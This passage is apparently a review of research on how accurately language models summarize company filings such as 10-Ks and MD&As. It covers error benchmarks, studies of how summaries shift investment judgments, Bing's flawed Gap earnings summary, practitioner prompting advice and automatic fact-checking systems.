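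These results don't measure how often figures are wrong, because many of the questions concern risks, strategy or management, and an answer can be wrong without containing a wrong number. Three model judges graded the answers, and their combined verdicts matched people's about 90% of the time. On questions about several years, wrong periods made up 5.0% of the errors, a larger share than in the other two groups, and invented trends made up 8.4%. These shares are only a rough guide, because a cause counted if even one judge named it.

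### Results for newer models

No one appears to have run FAITH on models from 2026. The closest recent results come from Zhu and colleagues, who asked models about debt, earnings per share and fourth-quarter results in financial statements. The digits matched the source for 99.6% of GPT-6 Astra's scored numbers, 98.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 91.6% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's. A program did the arithmetic, so these results show only how well the models read the filings and set up a calculation.

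These models still make the same kinds of misreading, though less often. In a table of executives' deferred pay at JPMorgan Chase, Claude Opus 5.5 misread dollars as thousands of dollars and reported $542 as "$0.54 million". The models also still sometimes get the direction of a change wrong. Across all three models and all types of question, 350 statements about a change had the right digits and said which way the figure had moved, but 20 of them gave the wrong direction. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on scanned US Treasury records, also lists a wrong sign or direction as the typical error in calculating a change between two periods. When agents read a single figure, the typical error was to take the number from a neighboring row or a total.

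Longer tasks remain much harder than reading or calculating a single figure. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* gives models a calculator and access to company filings, and sets them the work of a junior analyst. In June 2026, Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best overall score, 57.9%. The top scores were above 70% for general questions about reported figures, but only 23% for building financial models, which requires many calculations in a row. A single wrong key figure reduces an answer's score to zero, so one early mistake can lose all the credit for that answer.

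### What carries over to summaries

These tests are too harsh in one important way for a model that writes summaries, because Zhang and colleagues hid the number that a summarizer could copy. A model summarizing the Mohawk Commons purchase would not have to work backward from the mortgage, because the filing states the $20.2 million. Most of the numbers in the pilot could not be calculated from the tables, but a summarizer could read all of them in the text.

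Copying is also much easier than calculating. Rajpurohit and colleagues asked Mistral-7B for ten share prices, first from memory and then with the current price in the prompt. Its answers from memory were off by 210% on average, but it copied all ten prices exactly when they were in the prompt. A model that fails most calculations can therefore still report figures correctly if it copies them from the text. That fits the hand check by Cao and colleagues, which found few arithmetic errors. But some useful figures need a calculation. A 10-K often gives only full-year results, so to report the fourth quarter, a model has to subtract the results for the first nine months from those for the full year.

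In other ways the tests are too easy, because a summarizer has more to read and no question pointing it to a figure. The average input in FAITH was about 12,800 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, which is about a ninth of the length of the average MD&A in the study by Cao and colleagues.

*Fin-RATE* also tested GPT-5 on 500 of the single-passage questions when it had only the passages returned by a search. With the search method that produced the most correct answers, 40% of its answers were factually wrong, compared with 15% when it was given the right passage. The difference mostly reflects the weakness of the search, but a summarizing product that shows its model only selected parts of a filing would have the same weakness. None of these tests can show whether a model would leave out an important figure, because every question specifies which figure is needed.

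An accuracy of 95% on lookups therefore doesn't imply an error rate of 5% in summaries. The causes of error probably carry over better than the rates. Small and large models alike made mistakes about scale, column and direction, and each of these can produce a wrong sentence that reads well and contains a number from the filing. For the strongest models, arithmetic now seems a smaller risk than misreading what a number refers to. Researchers could measure how much harder or easier summarizing is by having one model summarize a set of filings and then asking it for the same figures one at a time, which none of these studies did.

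## Whether a summary changes the investment decision

A summary can report every figure correctly and still lead an investor to a different decision because of what it leaves out. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee and colleagues had language models judge a company's prospects from an original text and from a summary of it, then counted how often the judgment changed. With plain summaries of quarterly MD&As, it changed 31.5% of the time. This is good evidence that summaries alter the decisions of models that read them, but weaker evidence that they make those decisions worse. The study had no human participants.

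### Twenty bullets from a quarterly report

Lee and colleagues used 300 MD&As from 10-Qs and 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which managers discuss the latest results with analysts. All came from companies in the S&P 100, an index of large US companies, and covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. They prompted the main summarizing model, GPT-5.4-mini, to list the 20 most material facts from each text in exactly 20 bullets, with only one fact or figure per bullet. This reduced each text to about 4% of its length.

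Two other models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5, then acted as investors. Given either the original or the summary, they estimated the chances of three outcomes for the stock over the next quarter: bear (a loss of more than 5%), bull (a gain of more than 5%) and neutral (anything in between). Lee and colleagues told the models to ignore the company's share price, valuation and anything else they knew about it. The researchers averaged three runs for each text and counted the most likely outcome as the decision.

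The flip rate is the share of documents for which the summary leads to a different decision from the original. A second measure, total variation distance, shows how far the probabilities moved:

distance = ½ × (|change in bear| + |change in neutral| + |change in bull|)

It is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. Suppose a summary of the made-up Harrow Tools filing reports the fall in net income but leaves out the impairment charge that helps explain it. The table shows how a model might respond, along with two other made-up companies:

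| Company | Original: bear / neutral / bull | Summary: bear / neutral / bull | Distance | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow Tools | 25% / 50% / 25% | 55% / 35% / 10% | 0.30 | Yes |
| Company B | 10% / 46% / 44% | 10% / 44% / 46% | 0.02 | Yes |
| Company C | 5% / 90% / 5% | 20% / 55% / 25% | 0.35 | No |

The flip rate here is two out of three, and the average distance is 0.22. Company B's decision flips after a very small shift, while Company C's stays the same after the largest shift of the three. The flip rate is easier to understand, but it makes sense only alongside the distance.

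### How often the judgment changed

Models sometimes give different answers to the same question, so Lee and colleagues also had the two investor models read the original again. These are the averages for both models:

| What the model read | MD&A: flips | MD&A: distance | Calls: flips | Calls: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original again | 7.0% | 0.050 | 5.7% | 0.041 |
| Plain summary | 31.5% | 0.153 | 24.9% | 0.128 |
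| Summaries of separate chunks, joined together | 30.1% | 0.133 | 29.8% | 0.138 |
| Summary from a prompt that asks for context | 21.2% | 0.096 | 22.1% | 0.111 |
| Two models' summaries, merged | 25.6% | 0.121 | 21.7% | 0.114 |
| Better of two summaries, chosen by an audit | 19.5% | 0.096 | 19.9% | 0.106 |
| Original with low-information words deleted (LLMLingua) | 49.8% | 0.218 | 59.7% | 0.276 |

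Plain summaries of MD&As flipped the decision more than four times as often as rereading did. The average distance was three times as large, so not all the flips came from near-ties like Company B's. The result also held when Gemini chose among five outcomes instead of three. Plain summaries then flipped the decision 36.0% of the time, compared with 18.7% for summaries whose prompt asked for context.

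Chunking MD&A summaries had opposite effects with the two investor models. The flip rate was 37.0% with Gemini, higher than for a plain summary, and 23.1% with Claude, lower than for a plain summary. The models also differed in how often they changed their decision when rereading an MD&A. The published average and spread imply a rate of about 3% for one model and 11% for the other.

### What the summaries left out

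To find out why decisions changed, Lee and colleagues had a model split each original into atomic facts and sort them into three groups. Headline facts carry the main signal, such as a fall in Harrow's net income. Context facts affect how to read that signal, such as the impairment charge, last year's figure or a warning that a gain will not recur. The third group is boilerplate.

Context made up 25% of the facts in the MD&As but only 9% of those in the plain summaries, or about two bullets out of 20. The loss was smaller for earnings calls, which are shorter, so more of their facts fit into the 20 bullets.

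They then took the summaries that had flipped a decision, added back some omitted facts, and had the investor model read them again. Adding back context facts restored the original decision in 37% of the MD&A cases, compared with 16% to 19% for the same number of boilerplate or random facts from the same filing. For earnings calls, the figures were 33% and 19% to 27%.

This is the best evidence in the study that missing context causes some of the flips. But it leaves almost two-thirds of the MD&A flips unexplained, and the paper gives no result for restoring headline facts alone. The sorting also slightly favored the hypothesis, because the model that labeled the facts was instructed to consider whether removing a fact would change how the investor model read a headline. "Context" therefore partly meant "likely to affect the decision", and the test confirmed that the labels were better than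 chance at picking out such facts.

Adding irrelevant boilerplate restored the original decision in about one case in six, so some of the flips were fragile to begin with. The 7.0% flip rate from rereading an identical text does not fully account for this fragility, because a summary also changes the wording, order and length. Even a rewrite that kept everything important would probably flip more than 7% of decisions, so part of the gap between 7.0% and the 31.5% flip rate for summaries may not come from lost information.

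The prompt for plain summaries may also have made them worse than ordinary ones. It limited each bullet to one fact and prohibited combining them, which discourages a sentence such as "Net income fell by 31% after an impairment charge of $14.2 million". An analyst who asks for a summary without these restrictions would usually get sentences that link a result to its cause.

Many of the context facts behind the 31.5% are numbers, such as a comparison with the previous year, but others are warnings or explanations without any. The study does not separate them, so 31.5% is not a rate of dropped figures. The study does show that one figure's importance can depend on another. Because summaries include so few of the numbers in an MD&A, a model that uses its space for separate headline results will often leave out the figures that explain them.

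### Asking for context

The simplest remedy was a better prompt, with instructions to keep the comparison that gives each number meaning, such as last year's result or the company's own forecast. It also required caveats and offsetting evidence, but only where they would materially change the interpretation. The summaries still had 20 bullets and were about as long as before.

With the better prompt, the flip rate for MD&As fell by about ten points, a statistically significant improvement with both investor models, but the rate for earnings calls fell by less than three points, which could be due to chance. Summaries still flipped about three times as many MD&A decisions as rereading did.

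It is unclear how much of the gain came from asking for context, because the prompt also included details of the test. The summarizing model was told that another model would use its bullets to make a bear, neutral or bull judgment, and was instructed to write bullets that led to the same judgment as the source. An investor could give a similar instruction, but asking only for caveats and comparisons might not help as much.

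Lee and colleagues tried limits from 5 to 40 bullets on 150 documents, using plain summaries and Gemini as the investor. Longer summaries reduced the distance, especially between 20 and 40 bullets, but the rate of flips stayed well above the rate for rereading. This may be because a 40-bullet summary is mostly a longer list of headline results.

### Comparing summaries from different models

The decision can also depend on which model writes the summary. Lee and colleagues compared plain summaries from four models and found that, on average, summaries from two different models led to the same decision for about 75% of documents. Some of that disagreement is noise, since two readings of the same original matched only about 90% of the time. But the models also differed in direction. Some moved companies toward bear and others toward bull, so an investor who always uses the same model could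 get a consistent slant without noticing it.

The proposed solution, Agentic Context Compression, uses these disagreements. GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash each write a summary with the context prompt. An AI agent (a model that can use tools) then looks for claims that appear in only one summary or differ between the two, searches the original for the relevant terms, and reads short passages around them. It must make at least four such checks. It then picks the summary that overstates less or, if they are similar, the one that covers more of the important material. It can't edit the summaries because, in earlier trials, editing tended to remove the context again.

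One of their examples is an earnings call by Lockheed Martin, the US defense company. Managers described Golden Dome, a planned missile defense system, as an opportunity they could not yet quantify, and warned that they could not rule out further charges on older programs. GPT-5.4-mini called munitions and Golden Dome "the main new upside" and left out the warning about charges. DeepSeek kept both qualifications, so the agent chose its summary. With Gemini as the investor, the original and DeepSeek's summary both led to a neutral decision, while GPT-5.4-mini's led to a bullish one. Checking the numbers would have missed the problem, because the summaries differed in how certain they made the opportunity sound.

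Overall, though, the audit added little for filings. With Gemini as the investor, these were the flip rates for different ways of choosing between the same two summaries:

| Choice of summary | MD&A | Earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| Always GPT-5.4-mini | 21.3% | 21.5% |
| Always DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.3% | 22.6% |
| Random | 22.3% | 22.2% |
| Audit | 20.3% | 18.5% |

For MD&As, always using DeepSeek would have served an investor as well as the audit did, although nobody could have known that in advance. For earnings calls, the audit beat a random choice. Its advantage over GPT-5.4-mini's context summaries was not statistically significant for either type of document. The audit was cheap, raising the total cost for the MD&As from $8.06 to $9.07. For filings, the better prompt produced most of the improvement.

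### Whether the original leads to the right decision

The flip rate treats the judgment from the original as the standard. That makes sense if the model takes in everything it reads, but it may not. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Reading Is Not Using*, tested this by writing a risk paragraph for each of 12 US companies. One type of paragraph, for example, described a covenant, or condition of a loan, that the company was close to breaching. They put the paragraph into a condensed filing and measured

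influence = judgment with the risk paragraph − average judgment with a neutral paragraph in its place

They used five different neutral paragraphs, because even irrelevant text can shift a model's answer. Then they made the document longer by adding accounting and legal prose that had nothing to do with the company. The table gives the influence in percentage points:

| Length in tokens | 2,000 | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
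|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B: probability of recommending a sale | 3.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| qwen3.8-max: probability of default within a year | 6.1 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the longest documents, the disclosure paragraph affected the smaller model's judgment no more than irrelevant text did, even though the model found the disclosure for all 12 companies when asked about it directly. Similarly, in Liu and Liu's exploratory test with 20 complete 10-Ks, removing a real disclosure made essentially no difference to the judgment. The larger commercial model kept about half of the effect. The paper is a very preliminary draft, but its design is careful, especially in using neutral paragraphs to control for irrelevant changes.

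Some decisions may have flipped because the summary drew attention to an important fact that had no effect when the model read the full MD&A. The flip rate counts these flips as errors. A 250-word summary at about 4% of the original's length implies an MD&A of roughly 6,000 words, which is long enough for a small model to have overlooked something.

Ordinary summaries did not help in Liu and Liu's own tests, however. When a model took notes on one chunk at a time and then decided from them, the risk paragraph lost its influence at every document length, even 2,000 tokens, because the model left it out of the notes. A short, structured restatement of the facts about the risk did help when it was placed just before the decision and the filing was still available. In documents of 128,000 tokens, this raised the paragraph's influence to 8.5 points. But that is more than twice the effect in the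 shortest documents, and no one knows how large it should be. The method also requires someone to know in advance which risk to ask about.

Companies may be taking advantage of these weaknesses. Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026) reports that some now write filings in a way that makes AI models more likely to miss or downplay what executives don't want to highlight.

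The stock's actual return would be a better standard than the original judgment. Lee and colleagues report one test against returns, using an unnamed commercial forecasting product. They measured how well its predicted ranking of S&P 100 stocks matched their actual returns in the next quarter. The correlation was 8.3% higher with audited summaries than with the original documents and, by implication, about an eighth lower with plain summaries than with the originals. A good summary may therefore be more useful than the full text, and a poor one less useful. But they report only relative changes, so if the original correlation was close to zero, as is common in return forecasting, an 8.3% improvement would be tiny. The test also covered only three quarters.

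### The withdrawn claim that summaries are more informative

Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) reached a much more favorable conclusion in an earlier, widely discussed paper, *Bloated Disclosures*. They claimed that ChatGPT's summaries explained stock market reactions better than the original documents did. They withdrew the paper in October 2025 after one of them could not replicate key results.

They had used GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarize 1,790 MD&As from 2009 to 2020, along with 8,537 earnings calls. The model summarized each MD&A in chunks, which reduced the average length from 17,901 words to 3,779. They then scored the tone of each text with lists of positive and negative financial words:

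tone = (positive words − negative words) / (positive words + negative words)

A text with 30 positive and 70 negative words would score −0.4. Finally, they tested how well tone explained the stock's return relative to the market over two trading days from the filing date. They reported that the tone of the original MD&As had little or no relationship with returns, while a one-standard-deviation increase in the tone of the summaries went with a return 1.61 percentage points higher. They concluded that companies pad their reports and that ChatGPT removes the padding.

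None of these results can now count as evidence. The withdrawal does not prove the opposite, and it remains plausible that a summary can filter out noise. But people may still see the claim without the correction. Chicago Booth Review's *ChatGPT Could Help Investors Make More Informed Decisions* (2023) presented it to a general audience, although Kim said in the article that it was uncertain whether ChatGPT could directly help investors build better portfolios. A January 2024 version of the paper carries a notice that the authors were reevaluating their data, methods and conclusions.

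Even if the results had held up, they would have shown little about whether summaries report figures accurately. Kim and colleagues removed the tables before summarizing, and a score based on tone would be the same even if every number in the summary were wrong. Their claim could also be true if summaries often changed the investment decision, because a summary could match the market's reaction more closely than an original that contained a lot of distracting text.

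### Human readers and markets

No published study appears to have repeated the flip test with people reading company filings. The closest experiment used earnings calls and comes from a 2024 paper by Kim, Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and So. According to LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, participants received either the raw transcript or a GPT-4o summary written for novices or for experienced investors. They then predicted whether the company's earnings would rise or fall in the next year and divided an imaginary $1,000 between two stocks and cash.

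Summaries suited to the reader's expertise made sophisticated participants' earnings predictions 18% more accurate than the raw transcripts did, and unsophisticated participants' predictions 7% more accurate. This tests usefulness more fairly than the flip rate does, because it compares people's predictions with what happened. The comparison with raw transcripts is also relevant because the realistic alternative to a summary is often a person skimming a long document. But three of the study's authors also wrote the withdrawn paper, so an independent replication would be valuable.

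Wong, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Investor Engagement with AI-Summarized Disclosures*, ran a field experiment in China, where companies hold online meetings about their annual reports. They posted a five-point AI summary of the report for 762 randomly chosen companies and none for 343 others. Companies with a posted summary received an average of 19.9 questions from investors, compared with 14.3 for those without. In the first group, 57% of questions were on topics in the summary, compared with 50% in the second group, where investors never saw the summary.

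The summaries seem to have steered what investors asked about, especially among those who had asked nothing the year before, so a topic missing from a summary might get less attention than it deserves. The effect is surprisingly large, though, given that the average summary received only 23 clicks, about a tenth of the number of participants. Trading volume also rose, but the experiment did not test whether anyone made better decisions.

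Evidence from markets is less direct. UB School of Management's *When AI reads the fine print, markets begin to shift* reports that, after ChatGPT's release, better-informed investors traded less in companies with complex filings. AI may have helped other investors catch up, but the study looked at the release of a general tool, and few people may have used it for summaries. HEC Paris reports that summarization accounted for only 3.3% of retail investors' queries to a generative AI tool. They asked far more often for explanations, comparisons and assessments.

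How people receive the information also affects what they do with it. Croom (2025), in *Interactivity and Illusions of Ability*, gave participants two companies' earnings releases and a fictional AI tool. Some typed questions into a chat, while others saw the same questions and answers as a fixed page of text. Those who used the chat rated their ability to process financial information more highly but did worse on a quiz about the information. In a later experiment that included an investment decision, the chat again raised people's opinion of their ability when the task was complex, and this made them more willing to invest.

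## Errors in released products and reports from practitioners

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents, prompts and models. Errors in released products, and complaints from people who use models in their own financial work, give some idea of what goes wrong outside a test. The best public example is a February 2023 demonstration in which Microsoft's new Bing chatbot summarized a clothing company's quarterly results and got most of the figures wrong. Microsoft has long since replaced that system, but the case is still useful because anyone can compare the summary with its source.

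### Bing's summary of Gap's results

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, asked Bing for "key takeaways" from Gap's latest earnings report, according to Gordon (2023), in *Google wasn’t the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo*. Dmitri Brereton, an independent researcher, later checked the answer. Brereton's post, which the AI Incident Database's *Bing AI Can't Be Trusted* (2023) reproduces in full, quotes four sentences of the summary. They contain ten figures, shown here beside those that Gap Inc. (2022) reported:

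| Bing's summary | Gap's release | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales of $4.04 billion, up 2%; comparable sales up 1% | The same | Correct |
| Gross margin of 37.4%, adjusted for impairment charges | 37.4% before the adjustment, 38.7% after it | Context mismatch |
| Merchandise margin down 370 basis points | Down 370 adjusted, 480 unadjusted | Correct, but not labeled as adjusted |
| Operating margin of 5.9%, adjusted for impairment charges and restructuring costs | 4.6% unadjusted, 3.9% adjusted | Probably invented |
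| Adjusted earnings per share of $0.42 | $0.77 unadjusted, $0.71 adjusted | Invented |
| Full-year sales growth in the low double digits | No full-year sales forecast; fourth-quarter sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage | Invented |
| Full-year operating margin of about 7% | No such forecast | Invented |
| Full-year earnings per share of $1.60 to $1.75 | No such forecast | Invented |

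Four of the ten figures are right. Three of those are in the first sentence, which Brereton says was copied directly from the release.

The gross margin error is a typical context mismatch. Gap had written off $53 million on its Yeezy Gap line and reported the margin both with and without that charge. Bing gave the lower figure, which included the charge, but labeled it as excluding the charge.

The sales forecast could have done more harm, because an investor who relied on it would have expected growth from a company that was warning of a decline. Bing also wrote that Gap had "reaffirmed" this guidance, which made it sound like an established forecast.

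The source was an earnings release, which is far shorter than a 10-K or 10-Q. The margins and earnings per share appear in a bulleted list near the top, with their labels in the same sentence. So document length and the difficulty of reading tables don't explain the errors, unless the software gave the model only part of the release.

Brereton's own check confuses adjusted and unadjusted figures, as Bing did with the gross margin. The post corrects the fall in merchandise margin to 480 basis points "if we're adjusting for impairment charges", but 480 is the unadjusted figure. In Gap's release, adjusted gross margin fell by 320 basis points, which is the 370-point fall in adjusted merchandise margin less a 50-point gain on rent, occupancy and depreciation.

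### Where the wrong figures may have come from

Brereton calls the 5.9% operating margin "completely made up", and it does not appear in the release. But it can be calculated from figures that do. Gap's operating income of $186 million included an $83 million gain from selling a UK distribution center, as well as the $53 million charge. Gap's adjusted figure removes both:

(186 − 83 + 53) ÷ 4,040 = 3.9%

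Adding back the charge but leaving the gain in gives

(186 + 53) ÷ 4,040 = 5.9%

This may be a coincidence, and there is no record of how Bing arrived at the number. If Bing calculated the margin this way, the arithmetic was right and "adjusted for impairment charges" was literally true. The figure would still mislead an investor, because it includes a one-off gain but excludes a one-off loss. The mention of restructuring costs would also be wrong, since Gap's adjustment did not include any.

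The same approach does not explain the $0.42, which Bing described as also adjusted for tax impacts. The release lists a tax benefit per share of about $0.31 unadjusted and $0.33 adjusted. Subtracting those amounts gives $0.46 and $0.38.

Some of the other figures may have been out of date. In its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2021, Gap Inc. (2021) forecast adjusted earnings of $1.60 to $1.75 per share for that year, the same range that Bing gave for fiscal 2022. But the rest of Gap's earlier forecast, which included sales growth in the low-to-mid 20% range and an operating margin of about 6%, does not match Bing's figures.

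In the next part of the demonstration, Bing compared Gap with lululemon, another clothing company. It gave lululemon's quarterly earnings as $1.65 per share instead of $2.00. This wrong figure also matches an earlier one, the adjusted earnings per share that lululemon (2021) reported for the second quarter of fiscal 2021. Bing gave lululemon's gross margin as 58.7% instead of 55.9%, and it got Gap's cash and inventory wrong but lululemon's right.

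Two matches are suggestive, but companies publish so many earnings figures that a made-up number will sometimes equal an old one. An outdated figure would still count as invented under the definitions in the first section, because the source didn't contain it. The distinction matters more to a developer, because outdated figures would suggest that the system had mixed in other documents or training text, and that problem needs a different fix from a model making up numbers.

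### Why published errors give no error rate

One published case is enough to prove that a product can make a certain kind of error. Bing's summary shows that a commercial system could invent a company's forecast, even when the source was short and Microsoft had recorded the demonstration in advance. It gives no idea of how often this happened. The number of errors that become public is roughly

published errors = N × p × d

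where N is the number of summaries, p is the share with an error, and d is the chance that someone notices an error and publishes it. Suppose people read a million summaries and 100 errors become public. That could mean that 1% of the summaries were wrong and 1% of those errors came to light. It could equally mean that 20% were wrong and only 0.05% of the errors came to light. For a commercial chatbot, outsiders know neither N nor d.

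The chance that someone discovers an error also depends on factors unrelated to how serious it is. Google's chatbot Bard made one false claim about a telescope in its own demonstration that month. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost around $100 billion in market value after Reuters reported the mistake, according to Gordon. Bing's demonstration contained many more errors, but Brereton's post came out the following week. Brereton told CNBC that finding errors had not been the original aim, according to SW Times' *Microsoft’s Bing AI made several factual errors in last week’s launch demo*.

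Some kinds of error are also easier to notice than others. Anyone who follows Gap might question an invented forecast of double-digit growth. Readers who glance at the source may miss a correct number with the wrong label, and a dropped figure leaves nothing in the summary to question. Published cases therefore probably overstate how common invented figures are relative to the other errors. In Bing's summary, four or five of the ten figures were invented, whereas Cao and colleagues, checking by hand, found that invented figures were rare.

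Most summaries of company reports also have very few readers. Mistakes in newspapers are public, so Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, can keep a running list of those caused by AI. An analyst's private summary may have only one reader, and some summaries have none because a program passes them straight to another model. Klement (2026), in *Flippin’ heck*, warns that invented content is more likely to go unnoticed in such a chain, where nobody checks the output of every step.

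### What a forecaster found missing from 10-K summaries

Practitioners who read the filings themselves are better placed to notice omissions. FutureSearch's *How to Analyze 10-K Filings With LLMs (Without Getting Fooled)* describes one researcher's experience of using models to help forecast the revenues, margins and payouts of every company in the S&P 500. Plain requests for a summary produced text that seemed excellent. But the summaries concentrated on business descriptions, strategy and environmental and social disclosures, which rarely mattered for the forecasts, and did not reliably include seven kinds of detail that did:

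| Kind of detail | Example from the post | Found in, out of 50 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory limits with dates and amounts | Alliant Energy can't raise its base electricity rates in Iowa from October 2025 to September 2029, during an $11 billion investment program | 12 |
| Legal claims with amounts | Universal Health Services lost two verdicts totaling $180 million, with about 40 similar claims pending and $221 million of insurance left | 15 |
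| Dependence on a few customers or suppliers, over time | Apple's share of Skyworks' revenue rose from 58% to 69% in two years | 18 |
| Results by business segment | Qualcomm's operating margin was 71% in licensing and 30% in chips | 22 |
| Cash generated by sales | Supermicro's revenue grew by 110%, but its operations consumed $2.5 billion of cash | 14 |
| Reserves and insurance | Universal Health Services' self-insurance reserves rose from $25 million to $79 million | 11 |
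| Targets compared with results | Truist aimed for a return of 18–20% on tangible common equity and achieved 12.3% | 19 |

The last column shows how many companies had the detail, not how many summaries left it out. The post gives no omission rate and does not compare a plain summary with its filing. It reports no wrong numbers in the 10-K summaries, so it is evidence only about which details the summaries include.

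The examples do show why the missing details matter. A summary calling Alliant "subject to regulation" would be true but useless for a forecast. An analyst who knows the dates can assume pressure on margins until 2029 and a recovery in 2030, while one who knows of the restriction but not when it ends might assume it is permanent.

The segment figures show how a correct average can mislead. Suppose licensing falls from 20% of Qualcomm's sales to 15%, with the rest coming from chips, while the margins stay at 71% and 30%. (The shares are made up.) The combined margin before and after is

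0.20 × 71% + 0.80 × 30% = 38.2%

0.15 × 71% + 0.85 × 30% = 36.2%

The combined margin falls by two percentage points even though neither business has become less profitable. A summary that gave only the combined margins would report the fall correctly but omit the reason. FutureSearch says such details typically changed its long-term margin forecasts by one to three points.

Some of the missing details are not dropped figures as defined in the first section. Comparing targets with results usually requires an earlier filing, and a model given only this year's 10-K can't include last year's target.

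The seven categories also reflect the needs of one kind of reader. The author chose them by comparing model-written analyses with FutureSearch's own forecasts, then having a model pick out what had been most useful. This is close to the decision standard, which counts a figure as important if it changes what the reader does. But the author did not compare the analyses with what later happened to the companies, so the comparison cannot show that the added details made the forecasts more accurate.

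### The process FutureSearch adopted

For earnings releases, the author recommends one good prompt and the right documents. For 10-Ks, he or she suggests going through the filing several times, with a separate prompt for each kind of detail. The legal prompt, for example, covers each material case, the amount sought, the number of similar cases, the insurance coverage and the reserves. There are eight prompts, one for each category in the table and one for accounting changes that affect earnings.

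The author also tells the model to ignore material such as standard risk warnings, product descriptions, managers' biographies and unchanged accounting policies. This process saved hours of reading, though the author says only that it "may outperform" a single prompt. Adding the previous year's 10-K gave unclear results.

The advice fits Cao and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 reported far more figures when asked for them. Asking for the end date of a rate freeze also leaves the model much less to judge about what is important. But someone has to know in advance what to ask for, and a new risk that fits none of the eight prompts could still go unreported.

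Fixed thresholds can also cause a model to miss risks. The prompt about customers asks the model to flag any that account for more than 50%, or a rising share if the company claims to be diversifying. In another of the post's examples, a single customer made up 20% of Supermicro's sales but 44.8% of the money that customers owed it. The author considers this a possible sign of payment risk, but neither share is above 50%.

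Several prompts also ask the model to calculate margins, growth rates and ratios, which creates more chances for error. The published process has no step for checking the results against the filing. An analyst who adopts it should expect summaries to omit fewer figures, but has no particular reason to expect fewer errors in the figures they include.

### Feedback from two finance professionals

In *Comparing Open-Source and Commercial LLMs for Domain-Specific Analysis and Reporting*, two business controllers at Getinge, a Swedish medical technology company, reviewed summaries by GPT-4o and a local 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They found omitted drivers and wrong regions in the summaries.

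Their task differed from summarizing a filing, because the models received tables of changes in orders or sales by product line and region and had to explain the main movements in words. In one published pair of summaries, the human expert wrote that sales of a product line called Isolation had fallen in all regions, which GPT-4o did not mention. The expert also wrote that Service had risen everywhere, but GPT-4o mentioned only a rise in the US.

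The prompt may be partly to blame. It limited GPT-4o to four sentences, while the expert used six. It also banned numbers, which both controllers then listed as missing. Their feedback shows that a required format can make a model leave out useful information, but it provides no evidence about misreported values.

After the review, the researchers split GPT-4o's task into two prompts, one to analyze the table and one to write the summary. The analysis generally matched the data, but the summary sometimes omitted or contradicted trends that the analysis had correctly identified. Testing only how well the model read the table would have missed these errors.

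Both controllers considered the summaries a helpful starting point but wanted a person to review them before they went into a formal report. Two people at one company cannot represent the profession, but they were better placed than most investors to judge the summaries because they knew the business and could compare them with a colleague's summary of the same data.

### The regulator's warning to younger investors

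Ordinary investors may also misunderstand what protection they have if an AI tool is wrong. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, surveyed people aged 18 to 40 who invest or are considering it. According to International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says*, 44% wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information is regulated, and 32% thought they would receive compensation if acting on an AI tool's advice harmed them.

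The FCA says it does not regulate general-purpose chatbots, although tools designed to give financial advice would probably fall within its remit. It has not told investors to avoid AI. Lucy Castledine, its director of consumer investments, said AI can help people research companies and understand jargon, but they should keep using their own judgment.

The survey covered AI help with investing in general, not summaries of company reports specifically, but it suggests that warnings about accuracy may not be enough. Of the respondents, 73% acknowledged that AI can give inaccurate information, and 86% understood that they should check its sources. But 38% were happy to make an investment decision based solely on what an AI tool told them. If those percentages describe the same group, at least 24% understood the need to check sources and were still willing to rely on AI alone.

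## How well automatic checks find wrong figures

Few readers will compare every figure in a summary with the filing, so developers have proposed programs that do it for them. Many published error rates also come from these checkers, and the rates are too low when a checker misses errors and too high when it flags correct figures. The faithfulness score that Zhou and colleagues used depends on a model judge, and the pattern-matching detector in Li and Liu's training experiment flagged some amounts that the model had copied correctly.

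### Four ways to check a figure

One of the made-up summary sentences in the first section gave Harrow Tools' dividends as $18.5 million, which was the amount of its share buybacks. The correct figure was $6.2 million.

The simplest checker matches numbers by pattern. It extracts a figure such as "$18.5 million" from the summary, converts it to a standard form and looks for the same value in the filing, usually with some allowance for rounding. It would therefore pass a summary that used the filing's buyback figure for something else. This weakness is serious because, in the test by Zhu and colleagues, 67.5% to 81.8% of the numbers that failed, depending on the model, had the right digits or arithmetic but the wrong meaning.

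A claim-based checker splits the summary into claims that each state one fact, such as "Harrow paid dividends of $18.5 million in 2025". It then retrieves the filing's passages and table rows about dividends and compares the item, period, unit and value with the claim. If the figure is wrong, the checker should catch it, unless it retrieves the wrong passage or drops a detail such as the year when it splits the summary.

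A model judge reads the source and the summary and gives a verdict. It may detect a wrong figure, but the method doesn't require it to look the number up in the source. Many claim-based systems also use a model judge for the final comparison.

The last method doesn't check the summary against the filing. The software has the model summarize the filing several times and measures how much the versions differ, or looks at the probability the model assigned to each token. If some versions gave dividends of $18.5 million and others $6.2 million, the disagreement would be a warning. The method would miss a mistake that the model repeated confidently.

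### FinGround

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *FinGround*, describe a claim-based checker for company filings. It checks answers to questions rather than summaries, but the steps would be much the same:

1. **Retrieval.** The system searches the text and tables for evidence, keeping each table cell together with its row and column labels.
2. **Checking.** A model splits the answer into atomic claims and sorts them into six types. For a stated number, it compares the value, unit, period and company with a table cell. For a calculated one, it picks one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs and repeats the calculation, accepting results within 0.5%.
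3. **Rewriting.** The system corrects any claim that the evidence contradicts or doesn't support, and cites the passage or cell.

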